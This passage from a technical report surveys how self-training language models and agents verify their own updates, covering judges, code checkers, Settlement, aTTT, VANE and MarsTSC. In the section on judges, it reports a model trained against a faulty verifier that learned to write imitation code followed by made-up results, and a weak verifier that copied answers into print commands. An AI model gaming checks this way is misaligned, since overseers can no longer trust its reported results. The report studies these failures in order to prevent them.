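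Running code can reduce this problem. In T³RL, Qwen-3-4B scored 39.8% on AIME when it wrote its own checking programs, almost the same as the 40.0% it scored with a separate verifier. But Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored only 16.7% when it checked itself, compared with 20.8% with a separate verifier.

The interpreter runs a program as written, but it can't check that the program matches the question. Suppose a question asks how many ways three people can sit around a round table, counting rotations as the same. The answer is 2. A solution that overlooks the rotations gives 6, and a program that lists every possible order also gives 6, so the check confirms a wrong answer even though the program runs without error.

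A weak verifier may write code that doesn't calculate anything. One with 0.5 billion parameters often just copied the solution's answer into a print command, despite instructions not to, and other programs it wrote failed to run. With this verifier, T³RL reached 32.0% on MATH-500, below TTRL's 34.6%.

Translating a question into a formal statement for proof can introduce the same kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a proof checker certifies the formal statement it receives, which may not express the intended problem. In one system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

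### When the model outgrows its judge

A frozen judge also faces a distribution shift, because the model it checks keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. One reason, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, the weakest of three commercial models labelled nearly everything as correct.

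Training can also teach a model to exploit a judge's systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built faults into a verifier for arithmetic. When the verifier rejected correct answers at random, the model learned more slowly but reached a similar accuracy. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier. The original model rarely triggered this fault, so testing the verifier on that model's answers would have shown a low error rate.

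Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tried to prevent this by including generic answers such as "yes" and "0" in the judge's training, marked right or wrong like any other answer. Their judge also improved results on four sets of image questions excluded from its training. The recognition tests changed the style of the images more than their content, since all six used ImageNet's categories. On clip art, a much larger outside judge, with 27 billion parameters, did worse than the plain vote even with the best of four scoring methods (70.7% against 73.7%).

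TRUER's judge also made errors. After training on problems from 2024, it accepted 15% to 18% of wrong answers on AMC problems from 2023, compared with 38% to 52% for the same model without that training. With a smaller, untrained judge, Qwen3-1.7B scored 19.0% on AIME 2024, below the 20.2% it reached with TTRL alone. On one MATH-500 problem, the judge correctly rejected the answer 2, then gave the next candidate, 1, its top score of 9. The correct answer was 501, which none of the samples contained.

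Before relying on a judge, an operator can check for such failures by having people label some of the new questions, then measuring t and f on the model's own answers. The rate f needs particular attention on questions where the most popular answer is wrong. These measurements go out of date as the model changes, so the operator needs to repeat them.

### Tasks without a cheap check

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks which are accurate, need little computation and are hard to exploit exist only where formal rules settle the answer, as in proofs, running programs and games. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to test against the rules even if it was hard to solve. Questions of fact can't be checked this way. In Lu and colleagues' tests, verifiers helped less with general knowledge and specialist science than with logic and mathematics, because confirming a fact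 takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Searching a trusted text can supply that knowledge, but only if the text covers the question.

Open-ended writing and ambiguous advice may have no single correct answer to check against. Other tasks have one, but finding it is slow or expensive. A program can measure the intervals in a heartbeat trace, for example, but confirming a diagnosis may take a specialist, another test or weeks of waiting.

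## Testing an update on outside data before keeping it

When answers are slow or expensive to verify, an operator can test the update instead. The system updates a copy of the model, then compares the copy with the current model on data not used in the update. It keeps the update only if the copy does at least as well. This requires some trustworthy data, but not a correct label for every answer.

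*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, by Luo, Li and Ghanem, studies this approach in language models that train on their own output. The paper first explains why such models get worse.

### How a model comes to train on its own writing

A standard language model looks back over all the earlier text for each new token, which takes more computation as the text grows. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits the model to looking back over the latest 8,192 tokens and has it store older material in its weights. After every 1,024 tokens, the model takes one training step on predicting those tokens, which changes some layers in the last quarter of the network. With 131,072 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model that looks back over all the earlier text.

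The same rule applies to text the model writes. Once its output fills a batch of 1,024 tokens, the model trains on that batch, then uses the updated weights to write the next one.

Luo and colleagues ran this loop over streams of 128K tokens. Each stream opened with eight 1,024-token chunks from a book. The model then wrote 105 chunks, pausing 15 times for tests on later passages of that book. After each test, the program restored the earlier weights and context so the test passage couldn't influence the stream. One copy of the model kept the update from every chunk it wrote. Another copy also wrote and read its own text but discarded the updates from it.

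### What it costs to keep the updates

The tests measured loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(x_t)

Here p(x_t) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token, and n is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and each extra nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

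The harm from keeping the updates is the rise in loss with them minus the rise without them:

H = (L_last − L_first)_kept − (L_last − L_first)_discarded

| Model | First test | Last test, updates discarded | Last test, updates kept | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.35 | 3.38 | 6.39 | 3.01 |
| 760M | 2.79 | 2.94 | 8.94 | 6.00 |

The labels give the approximate number of weights, in millions. The 125M model initially gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 28. By the end, this was 1 in 30 if it discarded its updates and 1 in 600 if it kept them. A third model, with three billion weights (3B), had an H of 0.40 nats. The 3B model was trained differently, so its smaller H doesn't show that larger models are safer.

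The damage built up slowly. The two copies performed almost equally well over the first 8K tokens of self-written text, the length Tandon and colleagues had tested.

The problem occurs even without Tandon and colleagues' special training. Luo and colleagues also used Adam, a standard training algorithm, to update some of the existing weights of Qwen3-4B. Keeping the updates from the model's own text increased the loss by 1.23 nats. With steps a tenth of the size, the increase was 0.03 nats, too small to distinguish from zero.

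The same kinds of update help when the text is human-written. The two step sizes lowered Qwen3-4B's loss by 0.17 and 0.14 nats on such text. In one test of the 125M model, keeping updates from human-written text lowered the loss by 0.085 nats. The harm from self-written text at that size was about 35 times as large as that gain, so a rule that reliably stops the loop is worth using even if it rejects some useful updates.

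### What causes the damage

Most of the damage came from the feedback loop, in which the model trains on text shaped by its own earlier updates, rather than from machine-written text being poor training material. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model write every chunk while a separate copy trained on them. The second copy made just as many updates, but they could not affect the text it trained on next. This reduced the harm by more than 98%, to 0.05 nats at 125M and 0.07 at 760M.

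A related run with the 125M model and eight books also ruled out the amount of change in the weights as the cause:

| Training text | Final loss | Change in weights | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, updates kept | 6.51 | 0.86% | 99% |
| Own text, updates discarded | 3.68 | 0.50% | 2% |
| A frozen copy's text | 3.75 | 1.39% | 1% |
| Human-written text | 3.32 | 1.76% | – |

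The weights changed most in the run that improved the model. A cap of 1% on the total change would have stopped the useful run and allowed the harmful one to continue.

By the end, the failing model was writing almost nothing but repetition, and reading such text might by itself have worsened its predictions. To separate this effect from that of the updates, Luo and colleagues recorded a degraded stream and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books, once with updates off and once with updates on. At 125M parameters, the loss rose by 1.61 nats with updates off and by 3.87 with updates on. The tokens were identical, so the updates must have caused the additional 2.27 nats. At 3B, the updates added 0.19 nats.

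An operator can remove the damage stored in the weights by restoring the old ones, but also has to remove the degraded text from the model's context.

The third control isolated the effect of a single update. Luo and colleagues copied the 125M model and its context just before a chunk, let both copies process the chunk, and kept the update in only one. The table shows how keeping the update changed the loss, depending on what the model had done with earlier chunks.

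| Earlier in the stream, the model had | Loss on the chunk it trained on | Loss on the next human-written passage |
|---|---|---|
| discarded its updates | −0.137 | +0.005 |
| trained on a frozen copy's text | −0.145 | +0.002 |
| trained on its own text | −0.035 | +0.038 |

On average, an update made the model better at predicting the chunk used for that update but worse at predicting human-written text, so a falling training loss is not a reason to keep an update. In the model that trained on its own text, one update raised the loss on human-written text by 0.006 nats at the first self-written chunk and by 0.113 nats at the 97th.

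A short calculation shows how one update can have opposite effects on two texts. A small change δ in the weights alters the loss on a passage q by about ∇L(q)·δ. A plain training step on chunk x is δ = −η∇L(x), where η is the step size, so

change in L(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q)·∇L(x)

Learning x also helps the model predict q if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes q harder to predict if they point in opposing directions. Sun and colleagues give a condition of the same form for when rotation training helps recognition.

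Luo and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients, which is negative when they point in opposing directions. For the 125M model, the average cosine between gradients from self-written and human-written text was −0.005 when the model had discarded its earlier updates and −0.093 when it had kept them. The average between gradients from two human-written passages was positive in both cases. Updates tended to do more harm when their gradients more strongly opposed those from human-written text.

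### Most of the harm comes from a few streams

An average can make every late update look slightly bad. To check whether each one was, Luo and colleagues replayed passages from 24 self-written streams to each of three models, with and without updates, which gave 72 comparisons at each of seven points in the streams.

At the first point, updating on a passage raised the loss by an average of 0.044 nats, with a median of 0.042. At the last point, the average increase was 0.751 nats, but the median was only 0.006. Twelve of the 72 updates raised the loss by more than 0.5 nats, and all twelve came from four streams, each of which harmed all three models. The typical late update did little damage, so an operator can't tell which updates are dangerous from how late they come.

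Repetition is an imperfect guide too. In another test, giving repeated tokens less weight in training left 1.56 of 2.89 nats of harm.

### Settlement

Settlement, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, measures the effect of each update directly:

1. Form a candidate update δ from the latest chunk, leaving the accepted weights W unchanged.
2. Choose a passage q of human-written text that didn't produce δ. Settlement uses the next such passage to arrive, or saved text from the start of the stream if none does. Without a suitable passage, the candidate waits.
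3. Calculate the loss on q with the current weights, L(q; W), and with the candidate, L(q; W + δ), using the same context for both.
4. Keep the candidate if L(q; W + δ) ≤ L(q; W), and discard it otherwise.
5. Test the next candidate against the weights that result.

Candidate updates should be tested one after another, because two updates that each help on their own can do harm together. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its loss is (w − 1)². Two candidates each add 1.5 to w. Tested separately at w = 0, each lowers the loss from 1 to 0.25. If the first is accepted before the second is tested, the second test starts at w = 1.5 and shows the loss rising from 0.25 to 4.

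Luo and colleagues found the same effect in practice. When they tested 113 updates from human-written text against the same starting weights, all passed, but adding them together left the loss 1.09 nats higher than with no updates.

The next table compares Settlement with keeping every update. Negative numbers mean a lower loss than discarding every update.

| Stream | Updates kept by Settlement | Loss with Settlement | Loss with every update kept |
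|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written, 125M | 22 of 936 | +0.07 | +3.18 |
| Self-written, 760M | 18 of 312 | −0.02 | +1.26 |
| Human-written | 89 of 113 | −0.053 | −0.045 |

On self-written streams, Settlement rejected 98% of the updates at 125M and 94% at 760M. The remaining gaps are too small to distinguish from zero, but 12 and 4 books are too few to show that they are zero. Discarding every update does about as well on such streams and needs no test passages. Settlement is more useful when some updates are worth keeping. On human-written text, it kept 79% of the updates and did slightly better than keeping them all.

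Making updates smaller helped, but less than testing them did. In a comparison on four books, keeping every update raised the loss by 3.06 nats, keeping quarter-sized updates raised it by 0.90, and using Settlement with full-sized updates raised it by 0.04.

### Resets, real text and source labels

An operator can also interrupt the loop without testing individual updates. Luo and colleagues tried several ways to do this with the 125M model, using the six books from the main comparison.

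| Method | Harm remaining, in nats |
|---|---|
| Keep every update | 3.01 |
| Reset the weights every 32 chunks | 1.92 |
| Penalise repeated tokens while writing | 0.88 |
| Reset the weights every 8 chunks | 0.17 |

Frequent resets, which also protect image classifiers, removed 94% of the harm, but they erase useful updates too. On human-written text, resetting every eight chunks preserved only 44% of the benefit.

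Mixing human-written text into the stream can work even better, depending on how it is spaced. In their next experiment, Luo and colleagues had the model train on all 105 chunks and varied how many were human-written and where those appeared. The rows below are ordered from the shortest to the longest stretch of self-written text.

| Human-written chunks | Spacing | Longest self-written stretch | Harm, in nats |
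|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Even | 3 chunks | 0.07 |
| 21 | Even | 4 chunks | 0.08 |
| 11 | Even | 8 chunks | 0.44 |
| 33 | In bursts | 12 chunks | 0.72 |
| 5 | Even | 17 chunks | 1.03 |
| 0 | – | 105 chunks | 1.19 |

The harm rises with the longest stretch without human-written text, even when the total amount of that text doesn't fall. Eleven evenly spaced chunks protected the model better than 33 in bursts. An operator with little outside text should therefore spread it out. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) also found that timing matters. Across 24 schedules with the same number of updates, a 760M model's accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

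If a system has labels showing which text it wrote, it can reject every update from that text. With correct labels, this rule did slightly better than Settlement, with a final loss of 3.807 against 3.820. Luo and colleagues then corrupted the labels, so that the rule kept some harmful updates and rejected some useful ones. With 39% of the labels wrong, the rule's loss was 3.858, compared with 3.822 for Settlement. With every label wrong, the rule's loss was 4.254, compared with 3.824 for Settlement.

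Settlement used those labels only to find text for its tests. Even with every label reversed, it kept all 120 updates from human-written text and none of the 219 from self-written text. Luo and colleagues don't explain why the tests still worked when the labels pointed to the wrong passages, so it would be unwise to rely on this result elsewhere.

### Agents that learn from their own actions

Source labels don't help when every possible update comes from the model's own behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested two such cases, WebShop and ALFWorld. WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. ALFWorld is a text-based game about household tasks. In both, the agent trained on its own actions, and the updates carried over from one task to the next.

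For WebShop and ALFWorld, Settlement compared results on tasks instead of loss on text. In WebShop, it tested a candidate update after every 25 training episodes, using 10 validation episodes, and kept it if the average reward rose. In ALFWorld, the current and updated models attempted the same 20 validation tasks, and Settlement kept the update only if the updated model completed more of them.

| Updates | WebShop: exact success | WebShop: average reward | ALFWorld: success on unseen tasks |
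|---|---|---|---|
| All discarded | 16.0% | 0.33 | 86.8% |
| All kept | 10.5% | 0.44 | 27.6% and 18.7% |
| From a frozen copy's actions | 18.0% | 0.37 | – |
| Settlement | 18.5% | 0.38 | 91.0% and 90.0% |

The ALFWorld experiments used a smaller and a larger update size. With every update kept, two of the three runs at each size completed none of the 134 unseen tasks. Settlement avoided these collapses. It kept 12 of 36 batches of updates at the smaller size and 7 of 36 at the larger. In WebShop, it kept 10 of 180.

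The evidence that Settlement beats discarding everything is weaker. In WebShop, Settlement succeeded on about four more tasks out of 150, and Luo and colleagues did not ensure that the validation tasks differed from the final test tasks. Over all 274 ALFWorld tasks, Settlement succeeded 83% to 84% of the time, compared with 82% for discarding everything. Three runs are too few to establish such a small gain.

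The WebShop results also depend on how success is measured. Keeping every update produced the fewest exact successes but the highest average reward, which includes partial credit. Settlement selected updates by average reward, although exact success was the main outcome. An operator should use the measure that matters in practice to decide which updates to keep.

Testing on tasks can take a lot of computation. Each ALFWorld run made 12 decisions, and for each decision two models attempted 20 tasks apiece. This added 480 attempts to the 274 tasks of actual work.

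### Giving less weight to repeated text

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safeguard called aTTT that takes less compute. The agent trains a small set of added weights every five steps of a task, using its latest message, the latest observation or a summary of its progress. If the agent gets stuck, it repeats itself, and training on the repetition can keep it stuck.

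aTTT reduces the influence of wording that the agent has already trained on. For each token, it looks at every three-token sequence that contains it and counts how often each occurred in earlier training text during the task. If the highest count is f, the token's training weight is

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

A token in a new phrase has a weight of 1. If the phrase has appeared four times before, the weight is 0.2, and after 19 appearances it reaches its minimum of 0.05. New details in a familiar sentence can still keep their full weight, whereas skipping the whole update would lose them.

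With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, training on the agent's own messages gave these success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No updates | 50.7% |
| Ordinary updates | 53.1% |
| Skip highly repetitive updates | 53.8% |
| aTTT | 55.7% |

The differences between the updating methods are close to the uncertainty of each figure (1.4 to 1.9 points). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, aTTT raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7%.

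Wang and colleagues warn that new text isn't necessarily useful. A wrong idea in fresh wording still counts fully, because aTTT uses no independent evidence. aTTT also discards the added weights after each task, so its updates accumulate only within a task. An ALFWorld task lasts at most 50 steps, which allows about ten updates, far fewer than the 105 in Luo and colleagues' streams.

### Testing a robot's update on what happens next

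A robot receives new evidence from its cameras as it works. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to test updates to a model that controls a robot arm. In the camera-based version, the model also predicts a numerical summary of what the camera will show eight steps later. The prediction error provides a training signal without human labels.

An update could affect its own test if it changed the robot's actions and therefore what the camera recorded. VANE avoids this by applying the update to a hidden copy while the old version continues to control the robot. It then compares both versions' predictions at four later moments, and keeps the update only if it meets three conditions:

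- Average error falls for the parts of the image that the model was attending to when it proposed the update.
- Average error over the whole image doesn't rise.
- Error for the attended parts falls in at least three of the four comparisons.

Only 19.4% of the proposed updates passed the test. On four simulated tasks with a WidowX robot arm, the success rate was 67.5% without updates, 67.3% when the system accepted every proposed update, and 69.0% when VANE accepted only those that passed.

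On a second simulated robot, VANE's update procedure improved three versions of the model by 0.3 to 1.1 points and made a fourth 0.6 points worse. The camera provides independent evidence of whether the model predicted the scene correctly, but a better prediction doesn't guarantee a better grasp.

### Choosing the test data

An outside test can reject a good update if its data no longer match current conditions. In the worked example with two classes, the best boundary is 1.0 for the old sensor and 1.5 for the new one. Moving the boundary to 1.5 raises accuracy on new readings from 81.2% to 84.1%, but lowers it from 84.1% to 81.2% on readings saved from the old sensor. A test on the old readings would therefore reject the correct update.

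Luo and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty in their main experiments because the opening text and the later passages come from the same book. A system that moves between subjects, users or sensors needs test data from each of them, and someone has to know that the data are trustworthy. If the test set includes the model's own writing, even as copies made by users, the test may give better scores to the errors it is meant to catch.

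A useless update can pass by luck with 20 validation tasks, as it can with six held-back labels. If the two versions get different results on four tasks by chance, the updated one comes out ahead 31% of the time. Some of the batches that Settlement kept in ALFWorld may therefore have passed this way.

Reusing the same test for many decisions makes it more likely that a change will pass by luck. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it improves their score on the same 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, the agents still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those failed to improve accuracy on a separate test.

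ZayxShawn's remedy requires stronger evidence. It starts a score E at 1 and compares the old and new versions question by question. It multiplies E by 1.5 when only the new version is right, multiplies it by 0.5 when only the old one is right, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The system accepts the change once E reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions that only the new version answers correctly. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit applies to each change separately, so a system that tests hundreds of changes can still accept several bad ones.

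Testing updates on fresh questions also helps. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested updates from three systems that write their own training problems. Without a test, 47% to 77% of the updates were harmful. Keeping an update only if the updated model beat the current one on fresh questions cut the harmful share of kept updates to between 13% and 16%, and preserved 78% to 87% of the useful updates.

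If the system first chooses the best of several candidates, it needs separate questions for the final decision. With K candidates and m questions, Yang and colleagues show that the chance of any useless candidate scoring above a margin β on the questions used for choosing is at most

K exp(−mβ²/2σ²)

where σ measures the noise in the scores. Testing only the winner on m fresh questions removes the factor K. With ten candidates, the limit on false acceptance is then ten times lower for the same margin.

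Comparing each update only with the latest version can still miss a slow decline. If each update may lose up to half a percentage point on some secondary skill, 20 accepted updates can lose ten points while passing every test. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) therefore recommends also comparing such skills with a fixed earlier version, then trying an accepted update on a small share of the work before adopting it fully. Lonkar supports the proposal with proofs and a simulation but hasn't tested it on a working agent.

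An update that passes can also lose its value later. *SkillDuet* (Ji, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a fixed set of written advice while it trained on ALFWorld. The advice raised the model's success rate by 27 points on average during the first 50 training steps and by 10 points during the next 50, but lowered it by 2 points during the last 50. The model had changed during training, so an operator needs to retest old updates as well as new ones.

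## Rechecking a prediction and delaying the update

Sometimes an operator has no outside data left for testing updates. MarsTSC, the time-series classifier from the start of the report, gets at most six labelled examples per class and has used them all before it classifies its first unlabelled series. As precautions, it makes each prediction twice before learning from it, and it holds back every new note until later series seem to support it. Both precautions rely on the model's own judgement, so they work only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

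### Three roles and a bank of notes

Li and colleagues use one vision-language model in three roles. In their main tests, the model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Generator reads a series, chooses a class and cites the notes that support its choice. The Reflector looks for the reasons behind a right or wrong answer and tags each cited note as useful, neutral or useless. The Modifier turns those findings into edits to the bank.

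The first notes come from a warm-up stage. The model describes the typical shape of each class from line plots, and a calculation ranks statistics by Fisher score to find those that best separate each pair of classes. The score is high when the gap between two class averages is large compared with the spread inside each class. Three examples give only rough averages and spreads, so few-shot bias enters the notes at this stage.

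During training, the Generator classifies the labelled examples and the Reflector compares its answers with the true labels. After a mistake, the Reflector also receives a series from the correct class and one from the class the Generator chose, and looks for the difference the Generator missed. The Modifier can add, change or delete individual notes but can't rewrite the whole bank. Li and colleagues found that full rewrites erased useful information. A note that collects too many "useless" tags is deleted or revised.

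### What happens on agreement and disagreement

Once MarsTSC is in use, there are no true labels for the Reflector to consult. For each new series, the system takes these steps:

1. The Generator gives a first answer with its reasoning.
2. The Generator sees the series again, along with its first answer and reasoning, which the prompt describes as suspect. It looks for overconfidence or missed evidence, then answers again. The second answer is final and becomes the pseudo-label.
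3. If the answers agree, the Reflector and Modifier treat the series as an example of that class and refine the notes about it.
4. If the answers differ, they treat the series as a counterexample to the first class and sharpen the notes about that class.

IPEC skips an image when its prediction is uncertain, but MarsTSC can update its notes both when its two answers agree and when they disagree, so a wrong second answer can do harm in either case. If both answers are wrong and agree, the notes for one class take in features of another. If only the second is wrong, the notes for the correct class may end up excluding a real member of that class.

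### Three levels of trust

To limit this harm, MarsTSC sorts its notes into three levels:

- Prototype knowledge comes from the labelled examples. The system freezes it during use.
- Reference knowledge consists of notes that the model wrote during use and that later series have supported. The Generator can consult these notes, but its prompt marks them as suspect.
- Candidate knowledge consists of new notes. The Generator doesn't see them.

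Each candidate has a counter. Whenever the system assigns a later series to the candidate's class, it checks whether the series shows what the note describes. The counter goes up by 1 if it does and down by 1 if it doesn't. The system adds the candidate to its reference knowledge when the counter rises above 5 and removes the candidate when the counter falls below −2.

After promotion, the Reflector's "useful" and "useless" tags change the counter instead. A reference note whose counter drops below 5 becomes a candidate again. A newly promoted note has a counter of 6, so two more "useless" tags than "useful" ones demote it.

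For example, the task in the DodgerLoopGame dataset is to use daily traffic counts to tell days with a baseball game from normal days. Suppose the system has two candidate notes. One is that game days have a sharp surge lasting several readings, which is correct. The other is that game days have an unusually quiet morning, which was true of only one odd day. Each note's counter starts at zero and changes whenever the system labels a series "game day".

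| Series labelled "game day" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp surge (true) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6: promoted |
| Quiet morning (false) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3: removed | | | |

The false note never reaches the Generator, so it can't affect any answer.

How reliably this happens depends on s, the share of series assigned to the class that show the described feature. If each check is independent, the counter is a random walk that starts at 0 and stops at 6 or −3. The standard formula for such a walk gives

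P(promotion) = (1 − r³) / (1 − r⁹), with r = (1 − s)/s

When s is exactly one half, the chance is 3/9.

| Share of series showing the feature | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 92% |

The delay also holds back true notes. With s at 70%, the system takes about 13 series on average to promote or remove a candidate. The Lightning7 dataset has 73 test series in seven classes, or about ten per class, so many true notes would still be candidates when the test ended.

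### How a false note gathers support

The counter measures how often a feature appears among series that the model itself has assigned to a class. If the model wrongly associates the feature with a class, its own labels can raise the count that appears to support that association.

Suppose a stream has 50 normal days and 50 game days, with a late spike in traffic on 20 of the normal days and 40 of the game days. A late spike is therefore evidence of a game, but a candidate note states that a late spike suggests a normal day. If the labels were correct, 40% of the days labelled "normal" would have a late spike, and the note would have a 6% chance of promotion.

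Now suppose the model labels every day with a late spike "normal" and gets the other days right. Of the 90 days it labels "normal", 60 have a spike, so the share rises to 67% and the chance of promotion to 88%. The note can't have caused these labels, because the Generator hasn't seen it. But the model that wrote the note also labels the later series, so the same bias can produce both the note and the labels that support it, and the note adds to that bias once it is promoted.

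The rule also fails to test whether a feature is just as common in the other class, because it checks each note only against series assigned to that note's own class. The note "Traffic rises in the morning" would pass for both classes after six ordinary days, even though it doesn't help tell them apart.

Li and colleagues describe a case from DodgerLoopGame that shows both the weakness and the value of the counters. According to one note written during use, normal days can have large anomalies late in the evening. On a game day with a strong late surge, the Generator cited this note and answered "normal". The second pass cited two other notes written during use, along with the surge's duration over several readings, and correctly changed the answer to "game day". The misleading note had passed the gate, but the checks after promotion demoted and deleted it later in the run. The two better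 notes guided five and three correct answers, respectively.

### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The table shows accuracy on all twelve datasets with and without updates during use, and both versions answer twice.

| Dataset | Updates off | Updates on | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowHead | 69.1% | 76.6% | +7.5 |
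| DodgerLoopGame | 81.2% | 88.4% | +7.2 |
| Fish | 72.6% | 77.1% | +4.5 |
| GesturePebbleZ1 | 75.6% | 78.5% | +2.9 |
| Lightning7 | 79.5% | 82.2% | +2.7 |
| ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.0% | +2.0 |
| Worms | 46.4% | 48.1% | +1.7 |
| DistalPhalanxTW | 56.1% | 57.6% | +1.5 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0 |
| RacketSports | 52.6% | 52.6% | 0 |
| UMD | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 71.7% | 69.7% | −2.0 |

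Updating helped on eight datasets, made no difference on three and hurt results on one. The mean gain was 2.3 points, and more than half of it came from ArrowHead and DodgerLoopGame. The gains on Lightning7, ECG200 and DistalPhalanxTW each come from classifying about two more series correctly. If updating had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence that updating helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

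MarsTSC gained much more from learning from labels than from updating during use. It averaged 64.0% with only the warm-up notes. Refining those notes on the labelled examples raised the average to 73.2%, and updating during use then raised it to 75.5%.

A second comparison, on five datasets, includes a version that updates its notes after a single pass.

| Dataset | Two passes, updates on | Two passes, updates off | One pass, updates on |
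|---|---|---|---|
| DodgerLoopGame | 88.4% | 81.2% | 65.9% |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 97.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| DistalPhalanxTW | 57.6% | 56.1% | 48.2% |
| Fish | 77.1% | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| GesturePebbleZ1 | 78.5% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The single-pass version did worse than no updating on four of the five. Li and colleagues conclude that without the recheck, wrong reasoning contaminates the notes. That may be true, but the single-pass version also gives its first answer as its final one. If the second pass often corrects the first, removing it would lower accuracy even if the notes were identical. Li and colleagues don't report results for a version with one pass and no updates, which would separate the two effects.

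Accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction with updates off also differs between the tables, at 79.1% in the shorter one and 97.1% in the longer one. Updating therefore adds 18 points in the shorter table, by far the largest gain of the five datasets, but nothing in the longer one. For Fish and GesturePebbleZ1, the two tables differ by about a point or less. Without DiatomSizeReduction, the average gain drops from 6.5 points to 3.6.

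No reported test isolates the effect of the delay, because every version with updates uses the counters. The results therefore don't show whether waiting for a count above 5 works better than waiting for a count above 2 or using every note immediately. An operator could test this by running the same series in the same order with several thresholds, including one that promotes every note immediately.

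### Two failures of the second pass

Li and colleagues also describe two cases in which the recheck failed. In the first, a class 1 series from the Worms dataset looked unusually smooth for its class. In both passes, the system assigned it to class 5 and cited the same slow trend and long plateaus. In the first pass, it also cited a reference note it had learned during use. Because the two answers agreed, the series became a positive example of class 5 under the system's rules, and it could then support further notes of the same kind.

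The second case is from DiatomSizeReduction, whose classes differ in small details around a peak. The first pass correctly chose class 3 because the peak had a flat top. The second pass changed the answer to class 2, on the reasoning that the flat top was a recording artefact that had cut off a sharp peak. Because the answers differed, the rules made a true member of class 3 a counterexample to that class.

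The second pass kept the earlier answer too readily in the first case and abandoned it too readily in the second. Prompting the model to doubt its earlier answer more might prevent the first kind of error but cause more of the second. Li and colleagues say that the recheck reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and they cite these failures as a reason to delay updates.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

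A simple calculation shows how much an agreed answer is worth. Suppose a task has two classes and each pass is right with probability a. With probability c, the second pass copies the first. Otherwise it answers independently. The probability that an agreed answer is right is

P(right | agree) = [ca + (1 − c)a²] / [c + (1 − c)(a² + (1 − a)²)]

The numerator covers the ways in which both answers can be right. The denominator adds the ways in which both can be wrong. With a = 0.7, the results are:

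| How often the second pass copies | How often the passes agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84% |
| Half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

As copying increases, the passes agree more often and the operator learns less from their agreement. At the bottom of the table, every series passes the check, so the operator learns nothing from it.

Without labels, an operator can't tell from the agreement rate which row applies. Two independent passes that are each right 88% of the time agree on 79% of series, the same rate as the system in the middle row, and 98% of their agreed answers are right.

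This problem can occur without literal copying. If a model always gets 70% of series right and always misreads the other 30% in the same way, two completely separate runs will agree every time, and 70% of the agreed answers will be right. Repetition, like majority voting, removes random variation but leaves consistent mistakes in place.

In the same model, when two equally accurate passes disagree on a two-class task, each is right half the time. Treating the first answer as wrong, as MarsTSC does, is then no better than guessing at random. The rule helps only if the second pass is right more often than the first when they disagree.

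### When a second look improves the answer

Tests of language models on other tasks give some idea of how often that is true. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with answering the question again. Five models each did both ten times on MalAlgoQA, where they had to pick which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question. For four of the models, the two methods' scores were too close to distinguish. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9% when it revised its answer and 82.9% when it answered again.

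On a task that asked the models to rate film reviews from 1 to 10, all five moved further from the true ratings when they revised their answers. On a third task, about the order of events, the paper's summary reports no significant gain, but the detailed results show a significant one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 53.0% to 54.8%. People given the same instructions improved on average on all three tasks.

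These were mostly older models, but two newer ones followed the same pattern on MalAlgoQA. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% on its first answer to 83.1% on its second, and GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%.

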